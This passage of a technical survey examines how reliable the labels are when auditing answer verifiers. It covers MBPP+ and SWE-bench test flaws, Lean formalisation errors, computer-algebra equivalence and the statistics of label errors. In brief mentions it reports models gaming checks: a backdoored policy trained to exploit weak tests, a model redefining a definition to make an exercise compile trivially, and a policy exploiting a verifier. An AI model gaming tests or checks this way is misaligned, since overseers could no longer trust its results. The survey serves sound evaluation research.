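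The stronger suite here, the extra tests in MBPP+, includes none of the original tests on 313 of 378 tasks. The official MBPP+ score requires a program to pass both sets, but Zhang used only the extra tests. Of the 70,431 outputs that earned a reward from the extra tests, 987 (1.4 percent) failed the original ones. Some of these may be wrong programs that the extra tests miss, and others may be correct programs that the original tests wrongly reject.

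The main model produced 2,821 apparent false positives over five training runs with the original tests. Zhang had first planned to check only a sample, before starting the main runs. That check covered 24 outputs, but Zhang discarded it because 8 of the verdicts depended on peculiarities of the test suites. A second check, of 20 outputs already classified as wrong code, failed when closer inspection overturned 6 of those classifications. Zhang later calculated from the plan's figures that the second check had only about a 1 percent chance of passing. A new rule required any future check to have at least an 80 percent chance of passing if the labels were sound.

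After these failures, Zhang reviewed all 2,821 outputs. Written rules for each task sorted the outputs into wrong code and failures with another cause, and Zhang signed each rule after examining the evidence. The other causes fell into four groups:

- The expected result is wrong. One task asks for the longest run of capital letters, and the reference solution has a bug that makes it return 0 for "Aaa", where the right answer is 1. Correct programs fail 48 of the 102 extra tests.
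- The input breaks the task's own rules. One task accepts only whole numbers, but three tests supply values such as 1000000.0, which crash programs written for whole numbers. Zhang excused all 97 outputs that had failed on this task.
- The reference follows a convention that the task doesn't state. One task asks programs to remove names that start with a lowercase letter. The reference also removes names with a capital letter later on, so programs that follow the instructions fail 38 of 111 tests.
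- The program is correct but too slow for the suite's large inputs.

Under the first set of signed rules, 68.84 percent of the 2,821 outputs were wrong code. Revisions lowered the share to 59.91 percent and then to 47.57 percent, or 1,342 outputs.

Each revision of the rules could only lower the share of outputs counted as wrong code. An output that failed the extra tests counted as wrong code unless a rule exempted it, and the revisions only added exemptions while the total stayed at 2,821. The revisions could therefore only weaken Zhang's argument that the weak suite was rewarding real bugs.

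The final share can still be wrong in either direction. If Zhang overlooked a fault in the extra tests, 47.57 percent is too high, and if Zhang excused a failure too generously, it is too low. Zhang made all the rulings, so the share also depends on one person's reading of the task descriptions. The review covered only programs that passed one suite and failed the other, so it couldn't find wrong programs that both suites accept.

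The 95 percent interval for the share runs from 36.4 to 60.5 percent. Zhang calculated it by resampling whole tasks, because many of the 2,821 outputs fail the same task for the same reason, so a single ruling can change the classification of dozens of them. Treating the outputs as independent would have given a narrower interval, from about 45.7 to 49.4 percent.

Because the failures are spread unevenly across tasks, the average share of wrong code rises to 80.8 percent when every task counts equally. The extra tests were thus right about most failures on a typical task, but a few tasks with faulty tests produced a large part of all failures. The relevant figure for how much reward went to wrong code is 47.57 percent.

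Zhang repeated the review for the other two models and found shares of 45.37 and 62.78 percent. The higher figure comes from the least thorough of the three reviews, so it may partly reflect test faults that Zhang hadn't yet accounted for.

### How many rewarded programs were wrong

The study says in one place that these false positives make up 8.82 percent of rewarded outputs, and elsewhere about 15 percent. The published totals and pass rates imply that the main model produced 32,000 outputs while training on the original tests, and that about 18,800 of these earned a reward. The 2,821 apparent false positives are therefore about 15 percent of rewarded outputs, and the 8.82 percent figure is actually their share of all outputs.

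| | Apparent false positives | Confirmed as wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 2,821 | 1,342 |
| Share of all outputs | 8.8% | 4.2% |
| Share of rewarded outputs | 15.0% | 7.1% |

A third figure in the study implies that the share of rewarded outputs is 17.6 percent. That doesn't match the counts, perhaps because the figure was averaged differently over tasks or runs.

Apparent false positives make up 15.0 percent of the outputs rewarded by the original MBPP tests, which gives the tests an apparent precision of 0.85. The review raises this estimate to 0.93, assuming that every program that passed both suites is correct. The interval for the share of apparent false positives that the review confirmed gives a precision between about 0.91 and 0.945.

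The false positives were also easy to predict. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from each model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the 77 tasks with at least one such program, 45.9 percent of the outputs that the main model was later rewarded for were apparent false positives, compared with 2.1 percent on the other 173 tasks. An auditor who can't review everything could start with the 18 worst tasks, which account for about half of the apparent false positives, though some of these tasks rank among the worst only because their extra tests are faulty.

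In the preregistered comparison, training on the weaker tests hardly made the main model worse at new problems. The copy trained on the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the other copy, but scored only 0.20 points lower on tasks it hadn't trained on. The upper bound on that gap was 0.75 points, half of the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss.

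The models didn't learn to exploit the weak tests either, unlike the policy that Egashira and colleagues trained with the "python" trigger. The share of false positives among rewarded outputs didn't grow during training, and on most of the tasks with persistent errors, untrained models already gave the same wrong results. This is reassuring for short tasks and models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, but it is weak evidence about larger models, which may be better at finding gaps in the tests.

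### Flawed tests in SWE-bench

MBPP's tasks can be described in a sentence or two, but software repairs are harder to specify. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public code repositories and its tests from the developers who fixed each problem. They wrote the tests to check their own fix, which may not be the only correct one.

SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to remove the resulting errors. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported on a second audit, which found that many flawed tests had survived. It covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team confirmed any problem they raised. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or problem descriptions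 of 59.4 percent of these tasks.

In 35.5 percent, the tests required details of the developers' fix that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the problem description. A correct fix that uses any other name fails before the tests run. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1 percent had other flaws.

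Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described a similar audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts. AI agents then inspected the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken and no longer recommends it.

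| Audit | Tasks in the benchmark | Tasks reviewed | Flawed | Share of reviewed | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents | 731 | 286 | 200 | 69.9% | 27.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 731 | 286 | 249 | 87.1% | 34.1% |

The 59.4 percent and 30 percent figures have different denominators, so they don't show that SWE-bench Pro is the better benchmark. As shares of each whole benchmark, the figures are 16.4 percent for SWE-bench Verified and 27.4 to 34.1 percent for SWE-bench Pro.

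Both shares are closer to lower limits than to estimates, because nobody reviewed the remaining tasks in the same depth. For SWE-bench Pro, if the filter missed a flaw in 5 percent of the 445 tasks it didn't flag, the share would rise by 3 percentage points. For SWE-bench Verified, selecting tasks that o3 failed favours those whose tests reject correct patches. It could miss tasks whose tests accept wrong patches, since o3 could have passed those tests every time.

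The audit could also miss some overly strict tests. OpenAI found that the models it examined had seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes. If o3 had memorised a solution, it could have passed an unfair test consistently and kept the task out of the audit.

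Reviewers in the SWE-bench Pro audit looked for tests that are too lenient. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1 percent, a more than twofold difference on the same tasks. Reviewers can usually recognise an overly strict test because a reasonable patch fails it, but to recognise a lenient one, they have to think of a wrong patch that would pass.

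Like the results of the attacks on SWE-bench Verified, these figures are shares of tasks, not error rates. A test that requires a particular function name rejects every correct patch that uses another name, while a test that fails on an unusual input may reject almost none. Counting mislabelled patches therefore requires patches as well as tests.

The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro have since released a second version. According to Rajan, they repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks, which took 404 hours of engineering work. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version and had a model attack each one once. On 23 of them, the model found patches that passed without matching the reference's behaviour. Some of these differences may be harmless, as many of those in the training data were, but the repaired suite is clearly not yet a reliable source of labels.

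### Repair tests written by language models

Engineers' time is expensive, so developers increasingly ask language models to write the missing tests. Rajan examined how well this works on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 received a wrong patch that passed the existing tests and wrote new tests that the patch should fail. Another model call then judged whether each new test would block the patch.

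As the first section noted, 61.9 percent of the new tests rejected the reference patch. The auditor can at least detect these tests easily by running each new test on the reference patch and discarding any that the patch fails. Rajan calls this check the gate.

The model's judgments about the tests were unreliable even with the gate. Rajan ran the tests on both the reference patch and the wrong patch to see which ones worked. Of the judge's approvals that Rajan could check this way, 30 of 61 were wrong, and 16 of 42 were still wrong with the gate in place. The judge's approvals implied that seven tasks with exploitable tests had been repaired, but only one had.

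Running the tests gives much better results than asking a model about them. Rajan's later procedure produced a working test, one that the reference passes and the wrong patch fails, for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the agent's training data.

But that definition leaves out the flaw that OpenAI found most often. The gate shows that a test accepts one correct patch, but the policy may write a different one. The test that imports `get_annotation` would pass the gate because the reference patch contains a function with that name, and the tests for the three mathematical bugs would also pass. All of SWE-bench's tests passed on the reference patches, yet many rejected other correct solutions.

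An auditor can catch more of these faults by running each new test on several correct patches that solve the problem in different ways. A test that rejects one of them is probably too strict. Someone first has to confirm, without relying on the new tests, that those patches are correct.

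## Proof checkers and symbolic computation as the reference

A formal proof can cover every input or case at once, which no test suite can. A proof checker reads a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Most AI research on formal mathematics uses Lean. Lean's kernel, a small program that does the final checking, certifies that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but not that the statement matches the question and answer the auditor wants to label.

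### From a written answer to a label

Suppose a problem asks for all real numbers x with x² = 9, and the policy answers 3, missing −3. To label the output, a system extracts the answer, translates the problem and the answer into a formal statement, searches for a proof, and checks any proof it finds with Lean.

If the translation is "3² = 9", Lean accepts a trivial proof. The statement is true but weaker than the problem, because it leaves out the claim that no other number works. A faithful translation, "for every real x, x² = 9 if and only if x = 3", is false at x = −3, so it has no proof.

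| Step | Possible error | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | The problem is ambiguous or wrong | The proof settles a different question |
| Extraction | The system takes the wrong expression from the output | The label describes an answer the policy didn't give |
| Translation | The formal statement is weaker, stronger or about something else | A wrong answer gets a proof, or a right one can't get one |
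| Proof search | The search ends too early | A right answer gets no label |
| Checking | A bug or an added axiom lets a bad proof through | A wrong answer can get the label "correct" |

Errors in the last step are uncommon but do happen. Before version 4.20.0, a bug involving Lean's `apply?` command, which searches for a useful next step, could make Lean report success for a theorem that the kernel had never checked. The bug weakens the argument, made in an earlier survey cited by Gupta and Joshi, that a policy can't trick a proof checker. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) trace at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug. They recommend using a patched version of Lean, listing the axioms behind each proof, and avoiding unrestricted use of `native_decide`, which relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

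### How translations go wrong

Translation into a formal language is the weak step. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of problems in Lean, and several of their examples show how a bad translation would affect a gold label.

A problem from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and for when equality holds. A widely used Lean version contains only the inequality. If an output falsely claimed that equality holds for every isosceles triangle, a proof of this version would still pass Lean's check.

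Other translations have contradictory hypotheses, from which Lean accepts a proof of anything. In one problem about a sequence, the sum of the terms a_d over all divisors d of n is 2ⁿ for every positive n. The Lean version also allows n = 0. Lean's library defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so the sum is 0, but the hypothesis requires it to be 2⁰ = 1.

Lean's arithmetic can also reverse a label. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 1 − 4 is 0. One problem compares the set M of all numbers a² + 1 with the set N of all numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M is {2, 5, 10, …} and N is {1, 2, 5, 10, …}, so the right answer is that N contains M. In the Lean version, b = 1 gives 5 instead of 2, and N becomes {5, 10, 17, …}. A prover could then refute the right answer. It could also prove the wrong answer, that M contains N, if someone translated that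 claim the same way.

Leaving out a hypothesis makes a statement stronger, and often false, whereas leaving out a conclusion makes it weaker. But recognising a harmful omission takes mathematical knowledge, as one of the audit's examples shows. A textbook exercise on linear maps assumes a finite-dimensional space, and its Lean version doesn't. The result also holds in infinite dimensions, given the axiom of choice, which Lean's library uses, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it needs the finite-dimensional assumption. A proof of the more general Lean version would therefore also prove the exercise.

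To search on a larger scale, the researchers wrote programs that look for common hazards, such as a division without a guarantee that the divisor isn't zero. They ran these programs on 13 versions of the five benchmarks, with 10,318 problems in total. The programs produced 4,833 findings, of which 398 came with a mechanical proof that something was wrong, such as a counterexample or a contradiction among the hypotheses. Neither number is an error rate, because many findings are warnings that may be harmless and seven of the 13 versions are variants of one benchmark, miniF2F.

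The 398 proven defects are also unevenly spread. ProverBench, with 325 problems, has 208 of them, and the programs flagged axioms there 199 times. An axiom that assumes the claim makes the proof worthless, but the statement may still be a faithful translation. The full version of FormalMath has 141 proven defects among 5,560 problems, or about 2.5 per 100. The share of bad translations could be much higher, because these programs never compare a statement with the original problem and so wouldn't flag a mistranslation such as "3² = 9".

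### How reliable machine translation is

Benchmark makers can have people review a few hundred translations, but an auditor labelling thousands of outputs needs a machine to translate them into formal statements. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built to reward a policy without answer keys. For each problem, the system takes the policy's most common answer. One language model writes up to eight formal versions of the problem with that answer, a second selects a version it rates as faithful, and a third makes up to 16 attempts to prove it.

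On the training problems, the system had a precision of 84.5 percent and a recall of 88.0 percent. A language model judging the answers directly had a precision of 75.9 percent and a recall of 96.1 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute the system's false positives to the steps before the proof. This is consistent with their separate test of the model that checks translations, in which 87.7 percent of the translations it approved were faithful.

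The system looks better judged by its precision than by its false-positive rate. In one training run, 50.9 percent of the most common answers were correct at the start, and the system certified 53.0 percent. By the end, 67.9 percent were correct and the system certified 70.7 percent. If precision was 84.5 percent throughout, the system certified roughly 17 percent of the wrong answers at the start and 34 percent at the end. The verifier in the running example accepts 2 percent of incorrect outputs, so these labels would be far less reliable than the verdicts they were meant to check.

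Three models trained with the same system as a reward, plus a fallback reward for unproved answers, reached average scores close to those of models trained on answer keys (35.40 against 35.56 for the smallest model). A signal can therefore be accurate enough for training but too inaccurate for an audit.

Stronger models and more checking don't remove the problem. *TAOBENCH* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 exercises from Terence Tao's Lean version of his textbook *Analysis I*, which builds many concepts from scratch. GPT-5.1 rewrote each exercise with the standard definitions from Lean's library. Every rewrite had to compile, and GPT-5.1 then had to judge it equivalent to the original.

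People who had taken an equivalent course and had experience with Lean then compared the two versions and corrected the 33 issues they found, many of them subtle. If each issue affected a different exercise, 22 percent of the translations that had passed both automatic checks were faulty. This task was probably easier than an auditor's, because the originals were already formal and stated every assumption.

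Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model may get a file to compile by changing a definition. For example, it can redefine "Cauchy sequence" (a sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close together) to include every sequence, which makes an exercise about Cauchy sequences trivial.

Language models are more useful for choosing which translations experts should read. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six kinds of error in 92 translations whose errors they already knew. It found 91 percent of the errors, but only 24 percent of its flags were correct.

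Another check is to put a different answer into the same formal statement and search for a proof again. If the hypotheses contradict each other, the prover can prove every answer. The check can also expose some statements that are too weak. For example, replacing 3 with −3 in "3² = 9" gives a second provable statement, although 3 and −3 can't each be the complete list of solutions.

### What a missing proof shows

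A checked proof of a faithful statement is about the strongest evidence available that an answer is right, but failing to find a proof is not evidence that the answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues' system certified about 30 percent of the correct answers with one attempt per problem and nearly 90 percent with 16 attempts.

Even the choice of definitions can affect whether a model finds a proof. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B, an open model trained to write Lean proofs, proved 109 of Taylor and colleagues' 150 exercises in the library's definitions but 74 in Tao's, with 128 attempts at each. At least 35 true statements therefore went unproved in Tao's definitions although the same model proved them in the library's.

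Correcting a faulty statement doesn't guarantee that a prover will find a proof either. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 unprovable statements and corrected them all. Two provers had solved none of them before the corrections, and afterwards one solved three and the other solved two.

To label an answer incorrect, the auditor needs a proof of the negation. In the example, x = −3 satisfies x² = 9 but isn't 3, which refutes the faithful statement. If a question has exactly one right answer, a proof of that answer also shows that every different answer is wrong. The auditor can then use one proof to label all of the policy's final answers to that question, though not the reasoning behind them.

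Without negations, the method labels only correct outputs, so an auditor can estimate recall but not the false-positive rate or precision. Even the recall estimate may be too high, because the labelled outputs tend to be the easier ones. Chen and colleagues' translation model produced a statement that Lean could read for 97.1 percent of the problems in miniF2F, but for only 66.7 percent of those in AIME 2025, a harder competition.

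Suppose proofs provide labels for 400 of the 600 correct outputs in the running example. The verifier rejects 20 of these and 40 of the other 200, whose answers have more complicated forms. The measured recall is 380/400, or 0.95, but the true recall is 0.90. Experts would have to label the remaining outputs to correct the estimate.

### Checking formulas with computer algebra

When the answer is a formula and the auditor trusts the key, the label depends only on whether the answer is equivalent to the key. Computer algebra software, which manipulates formulas symbolically, can often decide this without a proof assistant.

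The software also first translates text into a formula. The text 1/2x could mean half of x or 1 divided by 2x. Gupta and Joshi report that in Xin's audit of mathematics checkers, two configurations of one library disagreed on 49.9 percent of the equivalent rewrites. An auditor therefore has to check how the software parsed both formulas before trusting its verdict.

The usual way to check whether two formulas are equivalent is to subtract one from the other and simplify the difference. If the difference becomes 0 by valid steps, the formulas are equivalent wherever those steps apply. For polynomials, expanding and collecting terms always settles the question. But Richardson's theorem shows that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a formula is always zero if formulas may combine ordinary arithmetic with functions such as sines, exponentials and absolute values. For such formulas,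 failing to simplify the difference to 0 doesn't show that an answer is wrong, just as failing to find a proof doesn't.

The auditor can get the missing evidence by evaluating both formulas at random points, because one genuine disagreement proves that they differ. Agreement is weaker evidence, though it can be very strong for polynomials. Two different one-variable polynomials of degree 10 or less agree at no more than 10 points. If the auditor picks a whole number between 1 and 1,000,000 at random and calculates exactly, the chance of hitting one of those points is at most 1 in 100,000.

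Other functions offer no such guarantee, as ln(x²) and 2 ln x show:

| x | ln(x²) | 2 ln x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.386 | −1.386 |
| 2 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| 7 | 3.892 | 3.892 |
| −3 | 2.197 | Undefined in the real numbers |

The two formulas agree at every positive number, so a program that samples only positive values will label them equivalent however many points it tries. That label is right if the question restricts x to positive numbers, but wrong if x can be any number except 0, because 2 ln x has no real value when x is negative.

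Many algebra programs use complex numbers by default and give 2 ln(−3) as 2.197 + 6.283i. A nonzero complex number has infinitely many logarithms, and the software returns only one. The returned value jumps across a line called a branch cut, usually the negative real axis, so rules such as ln(x²) = 2 ln x fail for some numbers. An auditor should give the software the question's domain and also sample negative numbers, values near zero and points on both sides of any branch cut.

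Sampling can still miss an isolated exception. The fraction (x² − 1)/(x + 1), from the earlier section on borderline cases, equals x − 1 except at x = −1, where it is undefined, and a random real number will almost never be exactly −1. Symbolic simplification usually misses the exception too because it cancels the common factor, so the auditor has to compare the domains separately.

Rounding can cause the opposite mistake. The formulas (1 − cos x)/x² and 2 sin²(x/2)/x² are equivalent for every x except 0, where both are undefined. At x = 10⁻⁸, ordinary computer arithmetic rounds cos x to exactly 1, so the first formula gives 0, while the second gives 0.5. The auditor should repeat the calculation with more digits before treating a disagreement as genuine.

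Simplification can also take very long, so auditors set a time limit. Outputs that can't be simplified within the limit get no label. If the auditor counts them as incorrect, the verifier will appear to have accepted a wrong answer whenever it accepts a complicated correct one that timed out. If the auditor drops them, the audit set will contain mainly simple formulas.

### Proving programs correct

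For programs, the formal statement is a specification. It describes the permitted inputs and what must be true of the output for each input. A program that provably meets the specification gets the label "correct".

Writing the specification is harder than it looks. Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and the specification requires that no number in the output be smaller than the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The auditor could add that the output must contain the same values as the input. If this only means that every value in one list must appear somewhere in the other, a program that sorts the list but drops duplicates still passes. The specification has to require that each value occur as often in the output as in the input.

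A specification can also be so strict that correct programs fail it. For example, it might require a program that sorts customers by age to keep customers of the same age in their original order, although the task doesn't ask for this. If no input satisfies a specification's conditions on the input, every program meets the specification.

As with mathematical answers, failure to find a proof doesn't show that a program is wrong. But negative labels are often easier to get for programs, because one permitted input that produces a wrong output is enough, and the auditor can confirm the error by running the program on it.

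Someone still has to check the specification itself. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers formally verified its code but needed extensive revision to match the specification to the intended behaviour. Studies of industrial projects also attribute a substantial share of the problems found during proof attempts to the specification.

The auditor can test the specification by checking that it accepts outputs known to be right and rejects deliberately altered ones, such as a sorted list with one duplicate missing. Someone who didn't write the specification should then compare it with the task description. Every program the policy writes for a task is labelled using the same specification, so this review is needed only once per task, but a mistake missed in review can produce wrong labels throughout the task, as a wrong answer key does.

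## How label errors distort precision and recall

Experts, constructed cases, test suites and proof checkers all produce some wrong labels. An auditor can calculate how these wrong labels affect the measured rates if the label errors are conditionally independent of the verifier's errors. This means that among correct outputs, a label is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the verifier errs, and the same holds among incorrect outputs.

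The calculation comes from medicine, where researchers often have to evaluate a new test against an imperfect one. For malaria, the reference is an expert with a microscope, and *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* points out that the individual microscopist's accuracy is usually unknown. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives the formulas step by step and shows that they match earlier ones by Gart and Buck, who called the apparent rates "co-positivity" and "co-negativity". Sherwin considers independence reasonable if, for example, the two tests work by different mechanisms.

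### The apparent rates

The formulas use six quantities:

- q is the share of outputs that are correct.
- s is the verifier's recall, f its false-positive rate and p its precision.
- a is the chance that a label accepts a correct output, and b the chance that it accepts an incorrect one.

Precision is the simplest. A share p of the accepted outputs is correct, and the labels accept a of those. They also accept b of the rest, so

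apparent precision = p·a + (1 − p)·b

For recall, label errors change the denominator as well, because the auditor divides by the number of outputs labelled correct. These are a mixture of correct outputs, q·a, and incorrect ones, (1 − q)·b. The verifier accepts a share s of the first group and f of the second. (Independence is what allows multiplying by s and f here.) This gives

apparent recall = [q·a·s + (1 − q)·b·f] / [q·a + (1 − q)·b]

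The outputs labelled incorrect are the remaining correct ones, q·(1 − a), and the remaining incorrect ones, (1 − q)·(1 − b). In the same way,

apparent false-positive rate = [q·(1 − a)·s + (1 − q)·(1 − b)·f] / [q·(1 − a) + (1 − q)·(1 − b)]

In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) set up the same equations for a judging model that people have audited. They note that if the human labels contain errors, the resulting rates describe the judge's agreement with the annotator, not with the truth.

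Suppose the labels in the running example are wrong 5 percent of the time in each direction, so a is 0.95 and b is 0.05. The table shows expected numbers, so some are fractions.

| Output and verdict | Number | Labelled correct | Labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 540 | 513 | 27 |
| Correct, rejected | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Incorrect, accepted | 8 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| Incorrect, rejected | 392 | 19.6 | 372.4 |
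| Total | 1,000 | 590 | 410 |

These counts give the same apparent recall (513.4/590, or 0.870) and false-positive rate (34.6/410, or 0.084) as the earlier comparison of single and double labels. Apparent precision is 513.4/548, or 0.937, instead of 0.985.

A developer who reads the roughly 35 apparent false positives to learn what kinds of wrong answers the verifier accepts will mostly find correct answers, because 27 of the 35 are mislabelled. The apparent false negatives are more reliable, since 57 of about 77 are real. The number of outputs labelled correct doesn't reveal the label errors, because it is 590, close to the true 600.

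### Good verifiers suffer most

The fewer real errors a verifier makes, the larger the share of its apparent errors that come from wrong labels. The 27 mislabelled outputs would count as false positives no matter how many incorrect outputs the verifier accepted. If it accepted 80 of the 400 incorrect outputs instead of 8, the audit would show about 103 false positives, and a quarter of them would be label errors. With 8, the share is 78 percent, and with none it would be 100 percent.

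In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), a classifier called Laya disagreed with the gold labels on about 140 of 1,065 test items. A second labeller, a language model from a different family, disputed 37 of the gold labels. Laya disagreed with the gold labels on 39.9 percent of the disputed items and 12.2 percent of the others, so only about 15 of its 140 apparent errors were on disputed items. Unless both labellers made the same mistakes, wrong labels explain at most about a tenth of Laya's apparent errors. If a classifier had only ten apparent errors on the same test set, wrong labels could explain most of them.

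Berriche and colleagues found that wrong keys were much more common among questions where most models rejected the answer key. Of the 998 questions, their checker identified 238 with wrong keys and another 16 on which both the key and the models were wrong, and left 91 undecided. Two annotators reviewed 50 of the checker's decisions and confirmed 46.

The size of the bias also depends on the verifier's quality. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, subtract the true rates from the apparent ones. With J again standing for recall minus false-positive rate, their results are equivalent to

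recall understated by (1 − q)·b·J / (share labelled correct)

false-positive rate overstated by q·(1 − a)·J / (share labelled incorrect)

Any verifier that does better than chance has a positive J, so independent label errors lower its apparent recall and raise its apparent false-positive rate. The bias grows with J. In the running example, a perfect verifier would appear to have a recall of 0.966, a false-positive rate of 0.073 and a precision of 0.95. No verifier could have a higher apparent precision, because the labels reject 5 percent of correct outputs.

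If a verifier is more accurate than its labels, scoring it against them therefore can't show this. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, simulated this case in medicine. The new test had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the reference had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.7, and 30 percent of patients had the disease. By the formulas above, the new test's apparent sensitivity is 0.53, far below the reference's 0.8. In simulated samples of 50 to 1,000 patients, the uncorrected sensitivity was consistently more than 0.1 too low.

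Labelling more outputs doesn't remove this bias and can make the result more misleading. With 100 outputs, a 95 percent interval around the apparent false-positive rate of 0.084 runs from about 0 to 0.17, which includes the true rate of 0.02. With 100,000 outputs, it runs from 0.082 to 0.087 and no longer includes the true rate. Choi and colleagues similarly point out that when an audit corrects for label errors, making it bigger doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how reliable the labels are.

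An auditor can also use the formula to work out how accurate the labels must be. This verifier's false-positive rate will be overstated by no more than 0.005 only if at most about 4 in 1,000 correct outputs are mislabelled as incorrect. The pairs of experts described earlier disagreed on a tenth or more of the outputs before adjudication, so their labels were then far from accurate enough.

### Two kinds of independence

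Label errors also pull measured overall accuracy towards 50 percent. The verifier in the example is right about 93.2 percent of the outputs but agrees with only 88.9 percent of the labels. An auditor who knows that 95 percent of the labels are right should revise the 88.9 percent figure upwards.

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measures accuracy against labels from a language model, then adjusts it downwards to estimate accuracy against human labels, using the rate at which the two kinds of label agree. In the running example, its formula lowers 88.9 percent to 85.0 percent, which is further from the true 93.2.

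The paper also assumes independence, but of a different kind, in which a prediction is as likely to match a wrong label as a right one. This assumption fails badly in the running example, where the verifier agrees with 93.2 percent of the right labels and 6.8 percent of the wrong ones. It is more plausible for a judge trained on the same language model's labels, since the judge may have learned the model's mistakes. The direction of the correction depends on which kind of independence an auditor assumes, so writing only that "errors are independent" leaves the direction unclear.

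### Which label error affects which rate

The two kinds of label error do separate damage. This table shows the running example with each kind alone.

| Label errors | Apparent recall | Apparent false-positive rate | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | 0.020 | 0.985 |
| Labels reject 5% of correct outputs | 0.900 | 0.081 | 0.936 |
| Labels accept 5% of incorrect outputs | 0.872 | 0.020 | 0.986 |
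| Both | 0.870 | 0.084 | 0.937 |

If some correct outputs are mislabelled as incorrect at random, measured recall stays accurate, because the outputs still labelled correct are a random sample of all correct outputs and the verifier still accepts 90 percent of them. The mislabelled outputs count as false positives when the verifier accepts them. Randomly mislabelling incorrect outputs as correct leaves the false-positive rate unchanged but lowers measured recall, because the verifier rightly rejects most of those outputs.

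An auditor who wants to measure false positives needs to recheck the labels marked "incorrect", especially where the verifier accepted the output. However, rechecking only those labels introduces another bias.

Labelling incorrect outputs as correct raises measured precision, and labelling correct outputs as incorrect lowers it. If a is the share of correct outputs labelled correct and b is the share of incorrect outputs labelled correct, the two effects balance when true precision is b/(1 − a + b), which is 0.5 if both error rates are equal. The audit overstates precision below that point and understates it above. Most answer checkers have a precision far above 0.5, so label errors will usually make them look less precise than they are.

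### When few or most outputs are correct

Recall and the false-positive rate depend on how often the policy is correct only when the labels contain errors. The table shows results for different policies with the same verifier and the same 5 percent label error rate.

| Correct outputs | Apparent recall (true 0.90) | Apparent false-positive rate (true 0.02) | Apparent precision | True precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
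| 10% | 0.617 | 0.025 | 0.800 | 0.833 |
| 60% | 0.870 | 0.084 | 0.937 | 0.985 |
| 95% | 0.898 | 0.460 | 0.949 | 0.999 |

When only 100 of 1,000 outputs are correct, 95 of them are labelled correct, along with 45 of the 900 incorrect ones. Almost a third of the outputs labelled correct are therefore wrong. The verifier rejects nearly all of these 45, and the audit counts each rejection as a false negative. The false-positive rate barely changes, because there are so few correct outputs to mislabel.

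When 950 outputs are correct, label errors instead distort the measured rate at which the verifier accepts wrong answers. The labels mark 95 outputs incorrect, but half of these are actually correct, so a verifier that accepts 2% of wrong answers appears to accept almost half.

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) found the same pattern by simulation. When 10 percent of cases were positive and 10 percent of the reference labels were wrong, a classifier with a true recall of 0.80 had an apparent recall of 0.50, while its specificity fell only from 0.80 to 0.79. Omurtag and Fenton likewise show that the gap between true and measured specificity grows steeply as a disease becomes more common.

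In reinforcement learning, a verifier's error rates can therefore seem to change during training when only the policy has changed. Suppose an auditor follows Gupta and Joshi's advice to measure both error rates at the start and end of training, and the policy goes from 10 to 95 percent correct. The apparent false-positive rate rises from 0.025 to 0.46, even though the verifier's true error rates are the same at both times. A policy that had learned to exploit the verifier could produce the same rise, so the auditor should have someone recheck the apparent false positives from the end of training before concluding that this has happened.

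### Ranking two verifiers

People who only want to choose the better of two verifiers can tolerate more label errors. If both verifiers judge the same outputs and the label errors are independent of both, the formulas give

apparent J = J × (share of "correct" labels that are right + share of "incorrect" labels that are right − 1)

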